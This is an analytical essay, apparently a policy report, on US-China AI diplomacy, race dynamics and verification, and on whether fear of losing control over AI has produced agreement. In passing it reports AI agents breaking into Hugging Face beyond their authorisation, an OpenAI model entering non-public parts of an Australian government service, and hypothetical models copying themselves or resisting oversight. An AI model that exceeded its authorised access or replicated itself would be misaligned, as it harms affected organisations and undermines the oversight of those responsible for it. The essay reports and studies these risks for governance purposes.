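They also find a case that the symmetrical illustration doesn't cover. A leading country may pause because it fears a disaster and expects to win anyway, while the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake. A shared fear of losing control then isn't enough to make both pause, since the trailing country has more to gain from taking the risk. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

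### Do warnings encourage racing?

Anyone who warns that AI may soon be too powerful to control is also telling governments that AI may soon be very powerful. In the illustration, suppose scientists persuade both governments that p1 is 20% instead of 5%, but also that V is 30 instead of 10. A country that races alone now gets 30 − 20 = 10, compared with 0 if both hold back. If it holds back while its rival races, it gets −50, compared with −28 if both race. Racing is again the best choice whatever the rival does, even though both governments believed the warning. With p1 at 20%, racing alone is better than mutual restraint if the warning more than doubles V, to above 20.

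The best reply is that the power that increases the prize also increases the harm. If V triples because AI is three times as powerful, L might triple too, from 100 to 300. Racing alone would then bring a loss of 60 for a gain of 30, and with p2 at 28% the two countries would again face the trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman rely on this connection when they argue that a weapon able to defeat any army would also be the worst one to lose control of. But officials may not see this. They have long experience of controlling dangerous weapons and none of being overpowered by one, so they might find the promise of power more believable than the danger.

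Roussel and colleagues find a second way a warning might backfire. In their model, countries race more readily if they are confident that someone can build superintelligence. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A scientist who persuades a government that such a system is coming might therefore make it less willing to pause. The model applies only loosely here, though, because its uncertainty variable mainly determines how much a lead matters.

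Warnings to officials sometimes begin with how powerful AI could become. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee about the dangers of advanced AI. He opened by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million of the best programmers. Some senators may have concluded that the country needed protection from such a model, and others that the country needed to have it first.

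The evidence that officials drew the second conclusion is thin. The closest example is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Katzke and Futerman report that in 2024 it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence. The commission clearly valued being first, but nothing they cite from its report links this to warnings about loss of control. Trump has also said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins", without citing such warnings as his reason.

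Some politicians instead see the warnings as a trick or a handicap. Kat Cammack, a Republican member of Congress, wrote that Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down", according to The Week. She seems to treat the fear as exaggerated, which in the model keeps p1 low instead of raising V. In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, the Chinese foreign ministry criticised him and objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Boston 25 News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*. His essay had also asked the United States to maintain its chip restrictions and slow China down, so the ministry may have objected more to this than to his warning about safety. An author who warns about loss of control can still accuse someone by framing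 them as an adversary.

However, concerns about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Roussel and colleagues argue that the public warnings of 2023 prompted the Biden administration's executive order on AI safety, the British summit and the first AI safety institutes. This suggests that the warnings made losing control look worse to governments, although the timing alone doesn't prove that they caused these decisions. But none of the governments stopped racing, and the same warnings could have made winning seem more valuable to them. Both effects are plausible, and nobody seems to have measured which is larger.

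### The problem of verification

If the situation is a trust dilemma, each country needs a way to know what the other is doing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, doubts that the United States could know what China is doing. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in an interview quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), contrasting AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

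Katzke and Futerman reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect, because the worse a race would be for both countries, the less confident each needs to be of the other's restraint. In the illustration, a one in six chance of restraint was enough at 20% and 28%, and even poor inspections might provide that much confidence. At 5% and 8%, knowledge alone doesn't help, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 5 by racing. Verification would help there only if the rival noticed the cheating quickly and started racing too. A country that cheated would then expect −8 instead of +5, so it would do better to keep the agreement.

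Inspection is a harder problem. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can find. They are much less hopeful about controlling AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and inspectors who checked them might learn other secrets. They draw on Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because countries must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers them.

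In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, the danger rises when teams know each other's abilities. With two hostile teams and the same assumptions as before, the chance of disaster increases from 50% to about 67%, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has reason to cut corners. An inspection that revealed how far behind China was might therefore do harm, even if it confirmed that China was keeping its promises. Ideally, inspectors would report only whether a country had complied.

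Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the more suitable areas of AI safety for rivals to work on together. But the Beijing red lines would be harder to check than a limit on the size of data centres. A satellite can show that a company has built a large data centre, but not whether a model inside it can copy itself. The company could be training that model for ordinary commercial customers.

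## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed on AI?

The US and Chinese governments have agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, that their officials will hold talks on AI, and that each side will warn the other of serious AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the American side also reported an unwritten understanding about military decisions. None of the IDAIS red lines appears in any of this. Nothing the two governments have agreed on AI involves inspecting each other, so they have not yet had to solve the problem of verification.

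The firmest commitments concern human control of weapons, which is a separate issue from loss of control of an AI system. If a general lets an AI system decide when to fire missiles and it follows its instructions perfectly, people have given up control of the weapons without losing control of the system. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the opposite case, because the agents went beyond what anyone had authorised and no army was involved. Officials on both sides use phrases like "human control" for either problem, so a promise about one is easy to mistake for a promise about the other.

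| Date | Occasion | Danger named | What they agreed | In writing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse and loss of control | To identify shared risks | Yes, one text for all signatories |
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | Runaway AI, by the American side | Nothing | Separate summaries only |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | AI deciding on nuclear war | People keep control of that decision | Yes, in each side's summary |
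| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Powerful models reaching non-state actors, according to the US | To hold talks | A Chinese statement, with few details |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Unspecified "risks" | A dialogue and an incident channel | Yes, in two slightly different wordings |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | AI acting alone in war (US); AI outside human control (China) | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to the US | No |

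### Bletchley and Geneva

At the British AI Safety Summit on 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This covers both misuse and loss of control, and the governments put misuse first, as the IDAIS scientists had in their first statement, published the day before. The governments were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but did not warn about one government using AI against another.

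The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop policies to address them, while accepting that countries' approaches might differ. They did not promise to limit any system, which made the declaration easy to sign. It is nevertheless the only text in the table in which both the US and Chinese governments name loss of control as a danger, and it is multilateral.

Two weeks later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times, and they authorised talks to begin in Switzerland the next year.

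Those talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments published separate summaries instead of a joint statement. In theirs, the Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, which went beyond the dangers the two countries shared.

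The Los Angeles Times did not name its four sources, and the former officials it quoted on the Chinese attitude were both American. A Chinese participant might say that a delegation from a country under export controls had good reason to raise them. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests another explanation for the mismatch. In this view, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations with the United States, much as it had seen earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks.

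The choice of delegates fits this explanation. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, while the Americans sent the National Security Council's senior director for technology and a State Department envoy for emerging technology. Chinese diplomats responsible for the whole relationship would naturally raise their biggest grievance about technology.

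The Geneva talks are therefore good evidence that a shared fear of losing control did not produce an agreement between the governments in 2024, but weaker evidence that Beijing thought the danger wasn't real. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that Chinese officials were as ignorant of the risks, or as uninterested in artificial general intelligence, as they claimed.

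In August 2024 Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, in Beijing. The Chinese press release pointed to a second round of the AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), but it did not take place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published on 3 September 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, called Geneva the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

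### The nuclear statement

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima in November 2024. Each government included this in its own summary of the meeting.

The presidents spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so their commitment is narrower than some accounts suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for example, described it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which usually means the whole system of sensors, communications and orders. A military could let AI interpret radar signals and recommend a response and still comply as long as a person gave the order, even if that person had five minutes and no independent way to check the radar.

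The statement does not address loss of control either. It would rule out letting even a perfectly obedient system launch a missile, but would not stop a company from building a system that could copy itself across the internet. Agreeing to it probably required little concession, since there is no sign that either country wanted to give a machine the decision to launch, but it still has some value. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

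He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks but said it did not seem very interested. According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel ended with the change of president, mainly because of who had staffed it. In mid-2026, Asia Society analysts still called the Lima statement the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI.

### Beijing, May 2026

Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, seems to have changed the administration's mind. People in industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about it in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency line before Trump visited Xi in May.

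The talks therefore resumed mostly because of concern about misuse. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who leads on relations with China, said in May that the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors (Quartz, 2026). The South China Morning Post (2026) also described concern about misuse in both countries. People worried about what someone could do with Mythos, and some may also have feared what it would do unprompted, but officials did not give the second fear as the purpose of the talks.

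Accounts differ on what the two presidents agreed in Beijing. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 19 May that they had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reported that they had discussed an official dialogue but not formalised it.

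Both accounts are probably right, because the presidents seem to have agreed in principle and left everything else open. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, noted in July that the governments had announced few details. Later that month, Quartz reported that they had not decided on attendees, a location or an agenda. One of its sources expected Beijing to spend a month working out which ministries to send. Bessent had hoped to start within four to eight weeks, but the two sides first recorded talks on AI four months after the summit.

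Quartz reported that China wanted technical rather than political talks this time, which would be a change from Geneva, where its diplomats were in charge. Some American supporters of the dialogue wanted it partly as a way to learn about China, which would have confirmed Chinese suspicions. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking gave the United States "visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

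### Washington, September 2026

The September agreement came during a dispute over distillation, the training of one AI model on another's output. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models this way. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing rejected the accusations as groundless.

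Domino Theory reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had met China's science and technology minister on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, and that both countries had signed the G20's Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Despite its headline, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one short sentence on AI, and the rest is about trade. Bessent told reporters that the two countries had established a dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

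Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas at the White House later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which differ slightly.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of it |
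| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The main difference is the name, since the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use this term (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). But the State Council kept "AI", and on 28 September Guo referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). The difference is harmless in itself because both names refer to the same technology, but it shows that the White House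 may announce an agreement between the leaders that Beijing is unwilling to repeat in its own words. That is a reason for caution about what Bessent reported from Shenzhen.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue had already begun. "Next exchange" implies an earlier one, presumably in New York on 20 September, but the Express Tribune described the November meeting as the first talks.

Neither government specified the "risks" in these texts. At the White House, Xi proposed that the two sides "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that he had also urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions. Bessent said future discussions could cover responses to critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state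 actors. American officials had thus started to mention loss of control as a possible subject for the talks.

The two governments still disagreed about who should govern AI. Guo wanted the United Nations to have a central role, but Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Both governments could accept bilateral talks, which allowed Washington to avoid an international regulator and Beijing to present the talks as a contribution to wider cooperation.

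### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November, eight days before the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit opened in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

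The IDAIS scientists had also asked for testing before release, in Venice and London. But Bessent proposed only to compare methods, so each country would still decide what to test and whether a model was safe enough. His phrase about human judgment could refer to weapons, to systems that escape their makers' control, or to both. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the arrangement contained neither item, so they were American hopes for the agenda and may not have been part of an agreed one.

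Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and each side emphasised something different afterwards. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026, alongside Bessent's version). Xi's request is general enough to cover loss of control, and it is the closest that either president came to the subject in Shenzhen. But Xinhua did not report that Trump accepted it, at least in the passages that Rediff and Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* quote.

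Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on military decisions. He described the agreement in more than one way, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* records:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
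- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These versions set different rules. Suppose a commander orders an offensive and sends a thousand drones that choose their own targets. This complies with the last version because a person launched the operation, but it breaks the first because the drones make military decisions with no human involved. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether choosing a target counts as a major action. An automatic system that shoots down incoming missiles would also break the first version, and neither country is likely to give up such systems.

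Even the strictest version requires only that a person be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told the US broadcaster VOA that China's army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure might rely on a machine's recommendations. The Beijing red line on self-improvement has the same weakness, because a person could give the required "approval" by relying on a machine's recommendation.

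VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which version the presidents had in mind, or whether Xi thought he had agreed to a rule at all. Xi did not mention the military in the remarks that Rediff and Veja quote. He may have asked for AI to stay under human control in general, and the Americans may have taken this as an agreement about war. Or the two presidents may have discussed weapons separately, and Beijing preferred not to publicise it. If both governments accept even the weakest version, they have gone further than in Lima, where their agreement covered only nuclear weapons. But each government put its 2024 commitment in writing, while the only source for the 2026 one is an American minister in a television interview.

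Trump made a broader claim on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the APEC summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so he may accept rules between two governments but see global rules as a threat. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations.

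The rivalry over technology continued throughout. On 16 November the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In the same interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

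### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments had scheduled another exchange under the dialogue by or in November. As of 17 November, they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes. VOA, in an earlier article on the incident channel, had expected the exchange around or during the APEC summit.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so both governments could count that conversation as the exchange. But reports published after the summit describe no separate session with its own delegations and agenda, and it seems more likely than not that none had taken place by the last week of November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may have left the session for a later occasion. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

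If the presidents' conversation was the exchange, the dialogue has so far taken place only on the sidelines of trade talks and summits. A president can settle in minutes what officials might argue about for months, but this format is poorly suited to comparing ways to test models, which Bessent had said he expected. Shenzhen may have met a more modest goal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

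### What would trigger the incident channel?

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident. The White House did not define the term in September, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could threaten national security, and in November of "serious" ones involving a country's own models. According to EconoTimes, the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Veja reported on 19 November that they would settle the details in the following days, but none seem to have come out of Shenzhen.

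Experts have suggested triggers of their own. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely one was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by AI that shuts down a hospital. The choice between these matters a good deal, as a few cases show:

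| Incident | Triolo's trigger | Chan's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into a company in the US or China but do little damage | Yes | Probably not |
| An agent accidentally shuts down a hospital's computers in either country | Yes | Yes |
| A model copies itself inside its developer's own network | No | No |
| Agents break into a government website in a third country | No, if read literally | Only if the harm is serious |

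The July break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the first row, so the channel would have been useful under Triolo's trigger but probably would not have been used under Chan's. The situation in the last row has also occurred. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Under a bilateral channel, the United States would have had no duty to tell China about the incident, although the behaviour might have interested Chinese officials as much as a break-in at home.

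The model in the third row would cross the Beijing red line on autonomous replication if nobody had approved the copying, but neither trigger would apply. Under these suggestions, the channel would operate only after something had gone wrong and affected outsiders.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can warn anyone. Triolo pointed out that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. A warning would then have to go through several stages:

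1. The company notices the behaviour and works out that its own system is responsible.
2. It reports this to its government.
3. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to pass on.
4. The other government receives the warning and decides what to do.

In July, OpenAI did not complete the first stage until a week after the attack ended. A government that mistook an accident for an attack might well retaliate before the warning arrived. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, also called the private sector's absence a gap in the plan.

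The channel's main purpose would be to prevent that kind of misreading. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche compared the channel with Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that named points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He saw it as an advantage that the two sides can start without strategic trust.

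Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would have the channel cover deliberate attacks using AI as well as accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. For deliberate attacks, it can probably help only when private criminals or terrorists are responsible. A government that had ordered an attack would either not call or call to deny it, and the other side would struggle to tell a false denial from an honest one.

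Experience with earlier lines of communication is mixed. The Straits Times recalls that in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. The incident channel is meant for accidents like this, which can look like attacks. Godek and Elmgren are more optimistic in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part. The incident channel could meet the last two conditions fairly easily, but it did not yet have a regular schedule. Triolo thought its survival in tense periods would depend on how well the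 two sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

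## Did the loss-of-control framing make agreement possible?

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed about loss of control, but they have also agreed about non-state misuse, and a separate group of security experts from the US and China has found some common ground on military AI. Concern about runaway systems probably helped bring the IDAIS scientists together, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for agreement, and it has not been enough to produce agreement between governments.

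The opposite view is that this danger let rivals agree where warnings about misuse, or about each other, could not. If that is right:

- Chinese and Western scientists should sign texts about loss of control, while comparable texts about misuse or rival-state use fail.
- Participants should give this as the reason they could agree.
- The two governments should find loss of control easier to agree on than the other dangers.

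### Which texts have succeeded?

Most of the evidence comes from the IDAIS statements and the talks between the two governments, but two other cases are useful for comparison. In May 2026, Singapore brought together experts, many of them from China and the West, to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the result and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In the other case, the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

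| Case | Main danger | What happened | Fits the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Both governments endorsed it | No |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Scientists signed | No |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Loss of control, raised by the US | No joint text | No |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | AI deciding on nuclear war | Both governments affirmed one principle | No |
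| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | Loss of control | Scientists signed | Yes |
| IDAIS London, 2026 | Non-state misuse | Scientists signed | No |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | Experts agreed | No |
| Declaration on military AI | Military use | Both governments declined | Yes |

Counting cases is crude because they differ in who took part and what the participants had to accept. But the London statement alone is a serious problem for the claim. In the text that Tsinghua University published, the signatories call the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological misuse capabilities a "common threat", which is the usual argument for cooperation on loss of control. They expect a serious AI-enabled catastrophe to destroy public trust in AI, much as the Chernobyl disaster set back nuclear power around the world. A terrorist attack on one country could therefore hurt AI companies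 in both, even though terrorists choose their targets.

The scientists already warned about misuse in their first statement, in 2023, so the order of events doesn't support the idea that they first agreed on loss of control and then easily added misuse once they trusted each other. There is also no public record of Chinese and Western scientists trying and failing to agree on misuse. Such a failure might well stay private, since organisers have little reason to publicise a draft that nobody would sign, but the claim that the loss-of-control framing made agreement possible needs at least one such case to support it.

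The Singapore group didn't have to choose between misuse and loss of control either. Casper and Mindermann list three research priorities that recent developments have made critical: preventing misuse and recovering from it, making open-weight models safer, and testing and controlling systems that resist oversight. They call the last problem "a major challenge to safety testing in practice", so they didn't play down loss of control to win support.

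Singapore is not an independent test, because at least eight of the 14 members of its steering committee had taken part in IDAIS, including all four founders. The wider group is more varied and includes people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Nobody from these companies signed any of the first three IDAIS statements.

The claim is stronger for rival-state use. No joint text by Chinese and Western scientists accuses either state, and neither the IDAIS signatories nor the Singapore group took up military AI. But Chinese and American scientists would be unlikely to sign a statement that called their own country the threat, so we would expect no accusations with or without the loss-of-control framing. A more useful question is whether experts from both countries can agree on limits to their own governments' use of AI, and the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua suggests that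 they sometimes can.

### What do participants give as the reason?

Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement, makes the most direct case for the claim. "People cooperate when interests are aligned," he told the Chinese news service Yicai (Jin and Qian, 2025, *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*). He contrasted AI takeover, which every country wants to prevent, with other areas where national interests diverge. He thought a country that discovered how to prevent a takeover would be happy to tell the others.

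This prediction is about governments, and Hinton did not say it explained how the scientists had reached agreement a few days earlier. It may also be too optimistic, because some safety methods make a system more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which can improve both its safety and its performance. A government that discovered such a method might prefer to keep it secret.

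The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) supports Hinton's view. An American group arrived in Shanghai on 22 April, three days after the London meeting ended, and spent six days there and in Beijing, focusing on loss of control. The visitors reported finding common cause. This suggests that Chinese interest in the subject had not faded when the scientists turned to misuse, but the account comes from the visitors, who had gone looking for agreement.

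Other people involved in these dialogues apply the shared-interest argument to misuse as well as loss of control. Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum works on building consensus about "loss-of-control and extreme-misuse risks", according to the Forum's page on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Casper and Mindermann call managing the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, starts from the danger of misaligned AI but also recommends that the two countries coordinate against malicious actors. Participants say that shared interests make agreement possible, but few say that only loss of control creates such interests.

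Dong Ting of Tsinghua University thinks that warnings of catastrophe haven't produced cooperation at all. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025) writes that scientists and officials nod at Hinton's speeches and sign declarations, and then their countries go back to competing. She thinks this happens because people can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon but have no comparable way to settle which AI risk is greatest, so each country promotes the definition that suits it. In her view, talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models is an American framing that makes Silicon Valley's companies essential partners in controlling the danger, while China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a "global public good".

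Dong's argument fits the behaviour of governments better than the behaviour of scientists. Thirteen people from China signed the Beijing statement, which refers to existential risks, and Western scientists in Venice signed one that calls AI safety a global public good. If these are national slogans, scientists on each side were willing to sign the other's. She may still be right that such signatures change little. She recommends letting different approaches compete instead of seeking one global framework.

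### Do governments and companies worry about the same things?

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared what each country tells its own people about AI. Saad Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement, so he was well placed to identify loss of control as the best common ground.

In April 2024, a month after the Beijing meeting, the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. They left out international declarations and think-tank reports to focus on each country's domestic position. They read every document in its original language, extracted 430 passages and sorted them by risk and governance method. Two researchers then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate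 or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; systems failing in unusual conditions; systems nobody can explain; weak cybersecurity; dangerous capabilities | Outside audits; registration; watermarks; tests of models, including deliberate attacks |
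| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

The strongest overlap on risk concerned ordinary product quality. Among the dangerous capabilities, the researchers found "quite strong" overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some on cyberattacks. There was some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but this was "undeniably a much more widely discussed issue in the U.S." This pattern is the reverse of what we would expect if the loss-of-control framing had made agreement possible.

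The agreement on weapons was also weaker than the grade suggests. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 safety standard but removed the passage from a later draft. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tested models on hazardous chemicals, but as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. American officials were instead asking how much more a would-be attacker could do with AI than with the internet alone.

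The comparison has other weaknesses. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded, while nearly half of the Chinese ones came from companies. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they sorted the passages. Policy has also changed, and the Chinese government's later Framework 2.0 does warn about the loss of human control.

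Even if the findings are right, they show what people were discussing, not what they would have signed. An issue that officials have hardly discussed may be easier to agree on, because no ministry or company has a position to defend. This might explain why 13 people from China signed a red line on self-replication when few Chinese documents dealt with the subject. If so, their signatures were weak evidence of official policy.

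Siddiqui and colleagues recommended that the two governments discuss how to test models for abilities relevant to national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Both governments worry about model theft, and both would fear private groups with serious hacking skills. The Safe AI Forum chose much the same subject for the London meeting, and in May 2026 Bessent cited the same danger as the reason for new talks. The researchers' recommendations were the better guide to what would bring the governments together, whether or not anyone was following them.

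The Geneva talks took place two months after the Beijing meeting. The scientists in Beijing had signed red lines against runaway AI, but in Geneva, by American accounts, Chinese officials dismissed such worries as academic. The danger and the countries were the same, so the difference must lie in who was talking and what they had at stake. The comparison isn't perfect, since the diplomats were also arguing about export controls and Chinese misuse of AI, but a shared danger was clearly not enough to make them agree.

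The governments' language in September 2026 is more encouraging for the claim. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes a Chinese summary that calls on the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and adds that AI "must be kept under human control". However, the summary calls for joint action only on misuse, and Lonergan takes the phrase about control as an echo of the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. She describes the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting what they build.

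### Can the two sides agree about war?

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The dialogue began four years before IDAIS and covers national security, which IDAIS has avoided. Any agreement it has produced would therefore be evidence that rivals can agree on more than loss of control.

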